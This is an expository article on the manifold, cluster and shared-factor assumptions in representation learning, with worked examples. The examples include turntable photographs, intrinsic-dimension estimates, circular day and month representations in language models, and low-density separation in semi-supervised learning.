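# The manifold, cluster and shared-factor assumptions in representation learning and interpretability

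## The three assumptions and the terms they use

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to describe its inputs, which engineers used to do by hand. When a neural network receives a photograph, each layer computes a new list of numbers from the pixel values or from earlier lists. This list is the network's representation, or activation, for that photograph at that layer.

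Much of representation learning rests on three assumptions about how data are arranged. The manifold assumption is that data lie on or near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space they are recorded in. The cluster assumption is that data form dense groups whose members tend to share a class. The shared-factor assumption is that a modest number of underlying variables produce many different inputs and matter for many different tasks. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, makes the same assumptions about activations as well as inputs.

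### Photographs from a turntable

An early computer vision experiment illustrates these terms. In *Visual Learning and Recognition of 3-D Objects from Appearance*, Murase and Nayar (1995) put an object on a motorised turntable and photographed it at 90 positions, four degrees apart, under each of five lighting directions. This gave 450 photographs of each object, each 128 by 128 pixels. Their recognition system included 20 objects.

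Each photograph is a list of 16,384 brightness values, so it is a point in a space with 16,384 axes. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates used to record each point, here 16,384. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set where the data lie. For photographs of a given object, it is only two if the lamp moves along a single arc, because the turntable's angle and the lamp's position then determine the photograph.

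A manifold is a space that looks flat close up and has the same dimension throughout, as the surface of the Earth does. Turn a cup by a fraction of a degree and its photograph changes slightly, so the point moves a short way; turn the cup and move the lamp through all their settings and the point sweeps out a two-dimensional surface. Since the turntable comes back to its start, the surface closes on itself in one direction, like the wall of a tube. Murase and Nayar warn that this smoothness depends on the object. On a very shiny or finely textured one, a small turn can change the brightness values drastically. (Interpretability papers often use "manifold" more loosely, for any curved set of low dimension.)

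The density of the data at a point is how closely examples are packed around it. The probability of a region is normally the density added up over the region's volume. If the data lie exactly on a manifold, this sum is zero, because the manifold is a surface with no volume in the full space of 16,384 dimensions, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* that the remedy is to add up along the surface only.

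A cluster is a dense region with sparse space around it. Suppose two of the objects are a cup and a toy car. Averaging a photograph of each, pixel by pixel, produces a double exposure that the camera would never take, so the straight line between the two points crosses empty space. The line between two distant poses of the cup also crosses empty space, because the surface formed by the cup's photographs curves away from it. But turning the table leads from one pose of the cup to the other through real photographs, while no movement of the table or lamp leads from the cup to the car.

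A factor is an underlying variable that helps to generate the data. In this collection, the factors are the pose, the light and the identity of the object. Pose and light are shared factors because they vary in the same way for the cup and the car, so a learner that worked out how shadows move across one could use that knowledge on the other. Murase and Nayar instead fitted a separate surface to each object and read the pose off that surface, so nothing about the rotation of the cup carried over to the car. With fewer than 20 numbers per photograph, the system still recognised the objects accurately and estimated pose with an average error of about one degree. The manifold assumption can evidently be useful even when a system does not exploit shared factors.

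### Why smoothness is not enough

The mildest assumption a learner can make is smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar correct outputs. The learner can then predict the answer for a new input from nearby examples, but the number of examples needed to have some nearby grows exponentially with dimension. At a spacing of 0.1, it takes about ten points to cover a line of length one, about a hundred to cover a unit square, and about $10^d$ to cover a $d$-dimensional unit cube. That is ten billion points in ten dimensions and $10^{16384}$ in the space of turntable photographs, far more than any collection of images could contain. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

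Statisticians have a more precise version. Suppose the learner must estimate an unknown function of $d$ variables from $N$ noisy examples, knowing only that the function cannot change faster than some fixed rate. Then no method can guarantee a squared error that shrinks faster than $N^{-2/(2+d)}$. Halving that bound takes four times as much data when $d = 2$ and 2,048 times as much when $d = 20$.

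Smoothness therefore has to be combined with another assumption. If the photographs of the cup occupy a two-dimensional surface, a grid over the surface takes about a hundred points, and 450 photographs are plenty. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with dimension, but the exponent is now 2 instead of 16,384. The cluster and shared-factor assumptions reduce the data needed in different ways. If a whole cluster shares a class, one label can be enough for all of it, and if factors combine freely, a learner can study them separately without seeing every combination.

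### A list of ten priors

All three assumptions appear in *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), a review that later papers usually cite by its 2013 journal date. The review explains what makes one representation better than another with a list of ten "priors", assumptions a learner makes before seeing any data. Bengio and his colleagues wanted priors general enough to help with many tasks, because local methods that rely on smoothness alone need examples for every rise and fall in the function they are learning, and the number of rises and falls can grow exponentially with the number of interacting factors.

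The manifold assumption is that "probability mass concentrates near regions" with far fewer dimensions than the space of possible inputs. It was meant to let a learner focus on these regions and ignore the rest of the space, with the representation serving as a coordinate system on the manifold.

Natural clustering assumes that the classes are "associated with separate manifolds" and that small moves along a manifold tend to leave the class unchanged. The Manifold Tangent Classifier used this assumption to improve classification. It first estimated the directions along the manifold at each training example, from the images without their labels, and then trained a classifier to ignore small steps in those directions. Its error rate on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits was 0.81%, a record at the time for methods with no built-in knowledge of images.

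The shared-factor assumption is that tasks are "explained by factors that are shared with other tasks". It was meant to let a learner use data from one task to improve performance on another. Bengio and colleagues cite two public transfer-learning contests that representation-learning methods won in 2011. These wins show that learned features were reusable, as the assumption predicts, but not whether the features matched the variables that generated the data.

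Of the seven other entries, the review calls only smoothness insufficient by itself. Temporal and spatial coherence extends smoothness to neighbouring moments and places. For example, the category of what a camera sees usually changes slowly, which gives a learner guidance without labels. Under the semi-supervised learning entry, whatever explains the inputs also explains much of the labels, so a large unlabelled collection can make up for a small labelled one. The remaining four entries describe the factors themselves. The first is that there are several factors, and what is learned about one holds across many settings of the others. The second is that they form a hierarchy, with abstract concepts built from less abstract ones, which was an argument for deep networks. The third, sparsity, is that only a few factors matter for any one input. The fourth, linearity, is that the factors in a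 good representation relate to each other in simple, "typically linear" ways. Interpretability researchers later built two of their main tools on sparsity and linearity.

The list is a set of working beliefs from the early years of deep learning, supported more by arguments and the success of methods that used them than by direct tests. In *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018) renamed the entries "meta-priors" and argued that essentially every method they reviewed relied on at least one. Researchers still build such priors into training. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), a model with 53 million parameters trained with six manifold priors at once learned all six structures better and sooner than the same model without them. This held in all eight repetitions, even when the model without the priors used its best learning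 rate of the six tried.

### How the assumptions fit together

The turntable collection satisfies all three assumptions. It forms twenty separate low-dimensional surfaces, which share the factors of pose and light. Tschannen and colleagues describe a standard model of this kind, a mixture in which each component represents a category and the variation within a component represents the factors that vary within that category.

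Any of the assumptions can also hold without the others. A standard example of a manifold without groups is the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) used it to test a method for finding curved surfaces. The paper also used 698 computer-rendered images of a single face, each with 4,096 pixels, which vary in two angles of pose and one of light. These images form one continuous three-dimensional sheet with no classes. Twenty round clouds of noise, each spread in every available direction, are perfect clusters but have no low-dimensional surface. A collection can also have both surfaces and groups but no shared factors, for example if the cup varies only in its rotation and the car only in how rusty it is.

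The shared-factor assumption is more closely related to the manifold assumption. If a few continuous factors produce the data through a smooth, noiseless process, the data cannot have more dimensions than there are factors. With many factors, the data need not be low-dimensional. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) gives the extreme case, in which the manifold assumption cannot hold because the recorded variables are all independent and each adds a dimension. The link also fails when the factors can only be on or off, because they then produce isolated points instead of a surface.

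Each assumption also comes in weaker and stronger versions, and arguments about them often go wrong because the two sides mean different versions. The strong manifold assumption puts every data point exactly on a surface. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) states this version and credits it to Bengio, Courville and Vincent, but they expect data only "in the vicinity of" a manifold. Their footnote also allows for several disconnected pieces with different intrinsic dimensions, now known as a union of manifolds. Random noise in a camera's sensor shifts every pixel of a photograph slightly, which pushes the points off the surface in all 16,384 directions. This refutes the strong version but not the weak one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues treat the exact surface as one of several ways to describe low-dimensional structure.

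Under a weak cluster assumption, two points in the same dense group probably share a class, and one class can span several groups. Mey and Loog, who study learning from partly labelled data, describe the assumption as a new definition of "close", in which two points are close if they are in the same cluster, however far apart they are in ordinary distance. Their formal version is very strong, since it allows exponentially fast learning. That strength also makes it easy to violate, because a single cluster containing two classes is enough.

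Shared factors can mean as little as some overlap between some tasks. A much stronger version fixes how the factors combine. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, observes that three classical methods, principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis and sparse coding, all assume that an observation $x$ arises as

$$x = Wh + \text{noise},$$

where $h$ lists the strengths of the factors and each column of $W$ is the pattern that one factor contributes. The methods differ in what they expect of $h$; sparse coding, for instance, expects most of its entries to be zero. The 2012 review called it "doubtful" that a linear formula of this kind could connect independent factors to complex real-world data. The linear representation hypothesis, on which much current interpretability work depends, uses nearly the same formula, with $x$ now standing for a network's activation.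 The doubt does not automatically carry over, because a network may have spent many layers turning a tangled input into something a linear formula can describe.

### Data, activations and pictures of them

That last point is an example of a general confusion about what a claim describes. "Cups lie on a manifold" could be about photographs of cups, the activations a network computes from them, or a visualization of either. Evidence about one of these is only weak evidence about the others.

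The same data can produce activations with different shapes, depending on what the network is trained to do. Training a network to name the object encourages it to map all 450 photographs of the cup to nearly the same place, which shrinks the surface in the data almost to a point. A network trained to report the angle of the turntable has to preserve the surface, and may place the cup's surface on top of the car's. An ordinary network, whose outputs change gradually with its inputs, can fold or flatten a surface but cannot raise its dimension. The difference between data and activations is greater for text, because a sentence is a string of discrete symbols and has no position in a continuous space until it is embedded in one.

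The method used to draw a picture of data can add structure to it. Murase and Nayar photographed each object every four degrees and drew the surface between those positions with smooth interpolating curves, so its smoothness between photographs comes from the interpolation. Isomap, Tenenbaum and colleagues' method, links each data point to its near neighbours, measures distances along chains of these links, and lays the points out in a few dimensions so as to preserve those distances. On the face images it found three dimensions, and its axes matched the true pose and light angles with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99. PCA, which fits only flat subspaces, overestimated the dimension of the same images. Isomap also produced orderly coordinates for a thousand handwritten 2s, which Tenenbaum and colleagues judged to have no clear manifold geometry. The method produces a tidy map whether or not there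 is a manifold. The face result is persuasive because the true angles were known and the axes could be checked against them.

Three interpretability methods recur in the debates over these assumptions, and all three work on activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers look at the inputs whose activations use a given vector and, if those inputs have something in common, treat the vector as a concept.

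A linear probe estimates a known property, such as the angle of the turntable, from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activation contains that information in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it.

Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations while it runs, most simply by adding a fixed vector to them. It tests cause and effect more directly than a probe does, but it can push the activations off-manifold, to values that no natural input would produce.

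## The case that data lie near low-dimensional surfaces

Any finite set of points lies on a one-dimensional curve if the curve can twist without limit. The manifold assumption is therefore informative only if it restricts which surfaces are allowed. In *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning*, Freeborn (2024) requires the surface to have fewer dimensions than the recorded data, a limited volume and a minimum "reach", and to pass within a small tolerance of the data. Reach is how far one can move away from a surface before there is no longer a single nearest point on it. A minimum reach rules out sharp bends and folds that almost touch.

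With a tolerance above zero, the assumption is that data can be compressed, so that a short list of coordinates nearly reproduces a long one. The exact version sets the tolerance to zero and usually adds that every point on the surface is a possible example. An argument can establish the approximate version without bearing on the exact one.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues give two intuitive reasons to expect photographs to lie near a low-dimensional surface. Picking pixel values at random would never, in practice, produce a photograph, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. A slightly deformed photograph is also still a photograph, so each one has close neighbours. Rarity alone is weak evidence, though, because a region can fill a tiny fraction of a space and still extend in every direction. An image from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has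 150,528 pixel values at the usual size. In that many dimensions, a cube with sides of 0.9 fills less than one part in $10^{6887}$ of a cube with sides of 1.

### Fewer dimensions, fewer examples

Learning theory offers a better argument. Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability on each example and adds them up. The number of examples it needs generally grows exponentially with the ambient dimension, but if the data lie on a surface, the exponent depends on the intrinsic dimension instead. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Divol that extends this to data concentrated around a surface. Narayanan and Niyogi (2009) proved a similar result for learning the boundary between two classes, and Narayanan and Mitter (2010) proved one for learning the surface itself.

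Neural networks often learn to classify images from a few hundred or a few thousand examples per class. This would be hopeless if images had no special structure, so Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues count the success of deep learning as strong implicit evidence for the manifold assumption.

The argument gives strong evidence that data have special structure of some kind. The theorems show that low dimension is enough to make learning feasible, but they don't show that it is necessary. For example, data whose recorded variables are all independent don't lie near a low-dimensional surface, but they are easy to learn because a learner can study each variable separately. Divol's result also covers data that lie only near a surface, so the argument gives no reason to prefer an exact surface to a compressible collection.

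### Measuring image collections

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, put numbers on this argument. Their estimator counts neighbours. On a $d$-dimensional surface, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about $2^d$, so in high dimensions most of a point's neighbours are almost equally far away. Suppose the calculation uses the $k$ nearest neighbours of an example, at distances $r_1$ to $r_k$ from nearest to farthest. The estimate $m$ at that example is then given by

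$$\frac{1}{m} = \frac{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_{k-1})}{k-1}.$$

When the distances are nearly equal, the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. Pope and colleagues averaged the reciprocals of these estimates over many examples, then took the reciprocal of that average.

| Collection | Estimate from 3 neighbours | Estimate from 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 13 |
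| SVHN (house numbers) | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 11 | 23 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 13 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 43 |

The estimates depend on the number of neighbours, and estimators of this kind have other problems. To check theirs, Pope and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture. They varied ten of the numbers, held the rest at zero, and generated pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog. The set of these pictures can have at most ten dimensions, and the estimates settled at around ten.

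Pope and colleagues used the same generator to test whether intrinsic dimension affects learning. They trained networks to tell basenjis from beagles in pictures made from 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers. With more free numbers, the networks needed more examples to reach a given error. The researchers then kept all 128 numbers free and resized the pictures, from 16 to 256 pixels on a side, which made little difference. This test was not very demanding, because their method of enlarging pictures only copies existing pixels. On pairs of classes from four real datasets, the pairs with higher estimated dimension generally needed more examples, but the order sometimes changed when there were few examples. They concluded that intrinsic dimension affects learning but is not the only factor.

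Low dimension does not by itself explain how well networks learn from images. At the best rate that smoothness alone can guarantee, halving the error takes $2^{14}$, or 16,384, times as much data at 26 dimensions and about six million times as much at 43. Both are far less than 150,528 dimensions would require, but still much too large to explain what networks learn from ImageNet's million or so photographs, so images must have further structure that networks exploit.

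### Evidence from generative models

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues find more specific support in the way generative models fail. Many of these models assign a probability density to every possible image, and training raises the density at the training images. Suppose that the images lie on a surface of dimension $d$ in a space of dimension $D$, and that the model spreads its probability over a thin layer of thickness $s$ around the surface. The density in the layer is then proportional to $1/s^{D-d}$. Halving the thickness adds

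$$(D-d)\log 2$$

to the log-likelihood of every image, the score that training tries to raise. With ImageNet's 150,528 pixel values and an intrinsic dimension of 43, the gain is about 104,000 each time.

The model can keep making this gain even when its estimates of which parts of the surface are common and which are rare are badly wrong. Researchers call this failure manifold overfitting. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that high-dimensional likelihoods must become numerically unstable when the data have low intrinsic dimension. They attribute several known faults of variational autoencoders and normalizing flows, two families of likelihood-based models, to the same cause.

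Diffusion models avoid the problem by learning to remove noise added to images during training. The noise spreads the data in every direction, so the density stays finite. Latent diffusion models first compress each image into a shorter code and then learn the distribution of the codes. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that this two-step approach approximately minimises the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the true one. Unlike a likelihood, this distance still makes sense when the data lie on a surface with no volume.

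This pattern is better evidence than success alone, because the manifold assumption predicts which models should struggle and how. The comparison is not controlled, since the model families also differ in architecture and training. It also cannot distinguish an exact surface from a very thin layer. If real images fill such a layer, a likelihood-based model can keep raising its likelihood by concentrating probability in a thinner region until it matches the layer, and most of the same problems arise before it gets there.

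### How correlation can produce a surface

None of this explains why data should lie near a surface in the first place. For photographs taken around an object, the physical set-up supplies a reason. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022), in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, look for a statistical reason that would apply to other data as well. In their model, the $j$-th recorded value of the $i$-th example is

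$$Y_{ij} = X_j(Z_i) + \sigma E_{ij}.$$

Here $Z_i$ is a hidden (latent) variable, such as the camera's angle, $X_j$ is a random function that gives the brightness of pixel $j$ at each angle, and $E_{ij}$ is noise with variance one. No term in the formula represents a surface in the space of pixels.

The surface appears when there are many pixels. Let $f(z,z')$ be the average, over all $p$ pixels, of the expected product $X_j(z)X_j(z')$. It measures how strongly photographs from angles $z$ and $z'$ are correlated. If $f$ is continuous, a classical theorem guarantees that each angle has a point $\phi(z)$ such that $f(z,z')$ is the dot product of $\phi(z)$ and $\phi(z')$. Now take two photographs and average their squared differences over the pixels. With enough pixels, this average settles near its expected value:

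$$\frac{1}{p}\lVert Y_i-Y_k\rVert^2 \approx \lVert\phi(Z_i)-\phi(Z_k)\rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2.$$

The noise adds the same amount to every squared distance, so it preserves the arrangement of the points $\phi(z)$. If different camera angles give different points, $\phi(z)$ traces a closed loop as the camera circles the object. Whiteley and colleagues call the effect a "law of large dimension" because extra pixels make the pattern clearer.

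One example is a set of photographs of a car, taken at viewing angles five degrees apart, with 110,592 pixels each. The first 20 principal components, the directions in which the photographs vary most, account for 91.5% of the variance. Plotted on the first three components, the photographs are spaced roughly evenly along a bent, twisted loop.

Their main theorem is about these principal component scores, not the raw data. In the raw data, noise moves each photograph about $\sigma\sqrt{p}$ from its noiseless version, which is as large as typical distances along the surface. PCA removes most of this noise. With enough examples, and many more pixels than examples, every score comes close to its point $\phi(Z_i)$, up to a rotation and a change of scale. So the model does have an exact surface, but the scores only approach it as the dataset grows.

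Wang (2025), in *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Whiteley et al*, credits Whiteley et al. with deriving geometric structure from statistical dependence, where others had assumed it. That seems right about the existence of the surface, but the model still assumes the surface's low dimension by using a hidden variable with few dimensions. The model also treats the functions for different pixels as independent, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent.

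### Circles of days and months

The evidence so far concerns data, and claims about activations need separate evidence. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave some of the clearest examples in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They used sparse autoencoders to search the activations of two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for concepts that take up more than one dimension. In both models, the activations for the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, as did those for the months of the year.

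A circle in a plot could be irrelevant to what a model does, so Engels and colleagues tested whether models use it. They gave Mistral 7B and a third model, Llama 3 8B, prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly; Llama answered 29 and 143. They then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. So for this task, two dimensions out of thousands carry most of the information that the models use about the starting day.

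GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions correctly. A circle can evidently form in a model that is bad at calendar arithmetic.

### Deriving the circle from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to how often words appear together. They begin with word embeddings, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. If $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies, the similarity of the two words is approximately

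$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

Embedding methods choose vectors whose dot products reproduce these similarities as well as possible. They do so by keeping the eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.)

Suppose that the similarity of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Let $s_k$ be the similarity of months $k$ steps apart, with the months numbered from 0 to 11. December is next to January, so $s_k = s_{12-k}$. The first row of the 12-by-12 similarity matrix is $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_{11}$. The matrix is circulant, which means that each later row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.

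To find its eigenvectors, try a wave that goes through $n$ cycles a year, with the value $\cos(2\pi nj/12)$ at month $j$. Multiplying it by the matrix gives, at month $j$,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{11} s_k\cos\frac{2\pi n(j+k)}{12} = \cos\frac{2\pi nj}{12}\sum_{k=0}^{11} s_k\cos\frac{2\pi nk}{12} \;-\; \sin\frac{2\pi nj}{12}\sum_{k=0}^{11} s_k\sin\frac{2\pi nk}{12}.$$

The last sum is zero, because the terms for $k$ and $12-k$ have equal similarities and opposite sines. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

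$$\lambda_n = \sum_{k=0}^{11} s_k\cos\frac{2\pi nk}{12}.$$

The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_n$. The same steps show that the sine wave is another, with the same eigenvalue. The case $n=0$ gives a constant list, $n=1$ to $5$ give five cosine and sine pairs, and $n=6$ gives a list that alternates between 1 and −1. Together these make up the full set of twelve eigenvectors.

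The constant eigenvector adds the same amount to every month, so it cannot tell them apart. If similarity falls steadily as the gap grows, the largest of the other eigenvalues is $\lambda_1$. Scaling its two waves so that dot products reproduce the matrix gives month $j$ the coordinates

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_1}{6}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12}\right).$$

These are twelve points on a circle, 30 degrees apart and in calendar order.

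For example, suppose each month has a similarity of 6 with itself, and similarity falls by one for each month of separation, reaching 0 for months half a year apart. Then $\lambda_1$ is about 14.9, $\lambda_3$ is 2, $\lambda_5$ is about 1.1, and $\lambda_2$, $\lambda_4$ and $\lambda_6$ are zero. The circle accounts for 83% of the variation among the months, and the faster waves account for the rest, bending the loop out of its plane. This is how Karkada and colleagues explain the "ripples" that other researchers had seen in such curves. A sequence that does not return to its start, such as the years of a century, gives an open curve.

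In Wikipedia text, the similarity of two months depends mainly on the gap between them and falls roughly exponentially as that gap grows. The predicted shapes match both word embeddings and the activations of large language models, although the proofs cover only the embeddings. Language models can also adjust a representation to its context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months' representations becomes more circular from layer to layer.

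The circle does not depend on the months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every month-to-month entry from a similarity matrix for 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out May). The season affects many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", and each month's similarity to these words keeps it in position on the circle. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so deleting 144 entries barely changes their eigenvectors. In this sense, a hidden variable, the time of year, shapes the statistics, much as the camera's angle does in the model of Whiteley and colleagues.

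*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the circle of months depends on a shortage of dimensions. The researchers trained small networks to record which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to "December". As the researchers added dimensions, the months moved towards separate, perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared. In these networks, the circle was a way to store correlated words in few dimensions, which directly supports compressibility.

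Such structure can also arise without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to predict which of two American cities lies further north or west, a task that requires their coordinates. Each pair appeared only once, so no cities were correlated, but the network still learned a map. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities it had not seen with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

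### What distance along a curve means

The circulant argument gives positions for a fixed set of words, while Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, consider a concept whose values may be continuous, such as a date or a hue. Their first hypothesis is that the concept's values and their representations correspond one to one and continuously. If so, the representations have the same topology as the concept, so a cyclic concept gives a loop and a concept with seven separate values gives seven points.

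Their second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, the cosine of the angle between two representations depends only on the distance $d$ between the values, and falls as $d$ grows. For small $d$, this means the cosine is about $1 - cd^2$ for some constant $c$. The representations have length one, so the squared straight-line distance between them is two minus twice the cosine, or about $2cd^2$, and the distance is about $\sqrt{2c}\,d$. Adding up many small steps shows that lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths in the concept, even if the curve bends through many dimensions.

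The tests gave mixed results. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But recent years are further apart, so distances along the curve did not match the number of years between them. Modell and colleagues then measured time by the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, the year GPT-2 came out, and these distances had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. They chose this scale after the simple one had failed, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. For dates of the year, in an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, the obvious circular distance gave a correlation of 0.97. The match was weaker for colours.

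In the OpenAI model, these matches appeared only after the researchers reduced the representations to a few principal components. The discarded components often had clear structure too. The curves are therefore good summaries of part of what the model represents, not exact surfaces containing all of it.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

An exact curve should have meaningful points between the ones researchers plotted. Engels and colleagues saw mostly empty space between neighbouring days in their plots, but they found that "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation a little towards Monday and "very late" moved it towards Wednesday. They took this as a sign of continuous time. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B from one day's average activation to the next and found that the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly.

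Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the gaps between neighbouring days on the circle represent times of day, and found little evidence that they do. In Llama 3.1 8B, the time of day moved activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than two minutes. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

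Steering early in the network also had a step-like effect, with the output hardly changing near each day and changing quickly between days. Steering close to the output gave smooth changes, which suggests that smooth behaviour is poor evidence of a continuous representation. Ordinary text did not fill the gaps between days either. In thousands of web excerpts that ended in the name of a day, the preceding words mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

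The weekdays are highly compressible, since two dimensions hold their order and models use them, but the continuous ring is an interpolation between seven points. This fits the derivation from word counts, which produces a point for each word and nothing between them. It also fits the first hypothesis of Modell and colleagues, if the concept is "day of the week" and not "time". Bhalla and colleagues concede that their use of the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They also found curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour, which vary continuously, so the exact version is more likely to hold for them. Gupta and colleagues leave those concepts to future work.

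## The case that data fall into separate groups

Gaps like those between the weekdays help a learner if the examples on either side belong to different classes, because one label can then apply to a whole group. Labelled examples are usually harder to get than unlabelled ones, since a person has to supply each label. Learning from both kinds of example is called semi-supervised learning, and Chapelle and Zien, in *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, considered the cluster assumption key to its success.

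### Clusters and low-density boundaries

In 2000 Matthias Seeger proposed that two points should have the same label if some path between them stays in regions of relatively high density. Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, made this precise. Choose a threshold $\lambda$ and keep only the region where the density $p$ reaches it:

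$$\Gamma(\lambda) = \{x : p(x) \ge \lambda\}.$$

Each connected piece of this region is a cluster. Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an example at $x$ belongs to class 1. The best possible classifier predicts class 1 wherever $\eta(x)$ is at least one half. The cluster assumption is that this best prediction is the same throughout each cluster, although individual labels can still vary.

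The clusters are the connected regions where the density exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Lowering $\lambda$ makes these regions grow and merge, and the assumption becomes stricter because each larger region must still have a single best prediction.

Low-density separation is the assumption that the boundary between classes runs through sparse regions. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2020) describes it as a special case of the cluster assumption, while *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* (Pavlidis, Hofmeyr and Tasoulis, 2015) treats the two as equivalent. The two assumptions are equivalent if "sparse" means that the density is below the same threshold $\lambda$ used to define the clusters, since a boundary that stays out of every cluster leaves each one entirely on one side.

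To choose a boundary under the cluster assumption, a learner picks a threshold, finds the clusters and labels each one, whereas low-density separation lets it look directly for the emptiest place to cut. In *Learning Low-Density Separators*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2008) measure how empty a flat boundary is by adding up the density along it. This total can be misleading, because a boundary through a wide region of low density can have a higher total than one that cuts through a small, dense cluster. The emptiest cut may also lie far out in the tail of the data, with every example on the same side. To prevent this, Pavlidis and colleagues only allow cuts within a certain number of standard deviations of the mean.

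### Two groups and two labels

Suppose each example is a single number. One group is spread evenly from 0 to 6 and the other from 8 to 10. The learner has one labelled example from each group, at 1 and at 9. Any cut between 1 and 9 fits both labels. The obvious cut, halfway at 5, misclassifies everything between 5 and 6, which is a sixth of the first group.

With 50 unlabelled examples added from each group, the largest gap within the first group will typically be about half a unit, and the largest within the second will be smaller. The gap between the groups is at least two units. One rule that Ben-David and colleagues study places the boundary in the middle of the largest gap. Here that point is close to 7, so every example is now classified correctly. The rule finds the boundary from the unlabelled examples and uses the two labels to decide which class is on each side.

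The same rule reduces accuracy if the class changes at 3, in the middle of the first group. The cut at 7 then misclassifies half of the first group, while the cut at 5 misclassifies only a third. More unlabelled examples would not correct the mistake, because the gap at 7 is real.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for any continuous density on an interval with a single point of lowest density, this rule eventually finds that point. They also proved that no rule can guarantee in advance how many examples this will take because, whatever the sample size, the lowest point may lie in a dip so narrow that the sample would probably miss it.

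### How quickly error can fall

Rigollet's main result concerns how much a learner gains from each extra label. Suppose first that the learner already knows the clusters, and that it predicts the majority class among the labelled examples in each one. For cluster $T_j$, let

$$\delta_j = \int_{T_j} |2\eta(x)-1|\,p(x)\,dx.$$

$\delta_j$ is the cluster's share of the data multiplied by how lopsided its labels are on average. A cluster with half the data and a single class has $\delta_j = 0.5$. If a tenth of its labels are from the other class, $\delta_j$ is 0.4, and if both classes are equally likely throughout the cluster, $\delta_j$ is zero.

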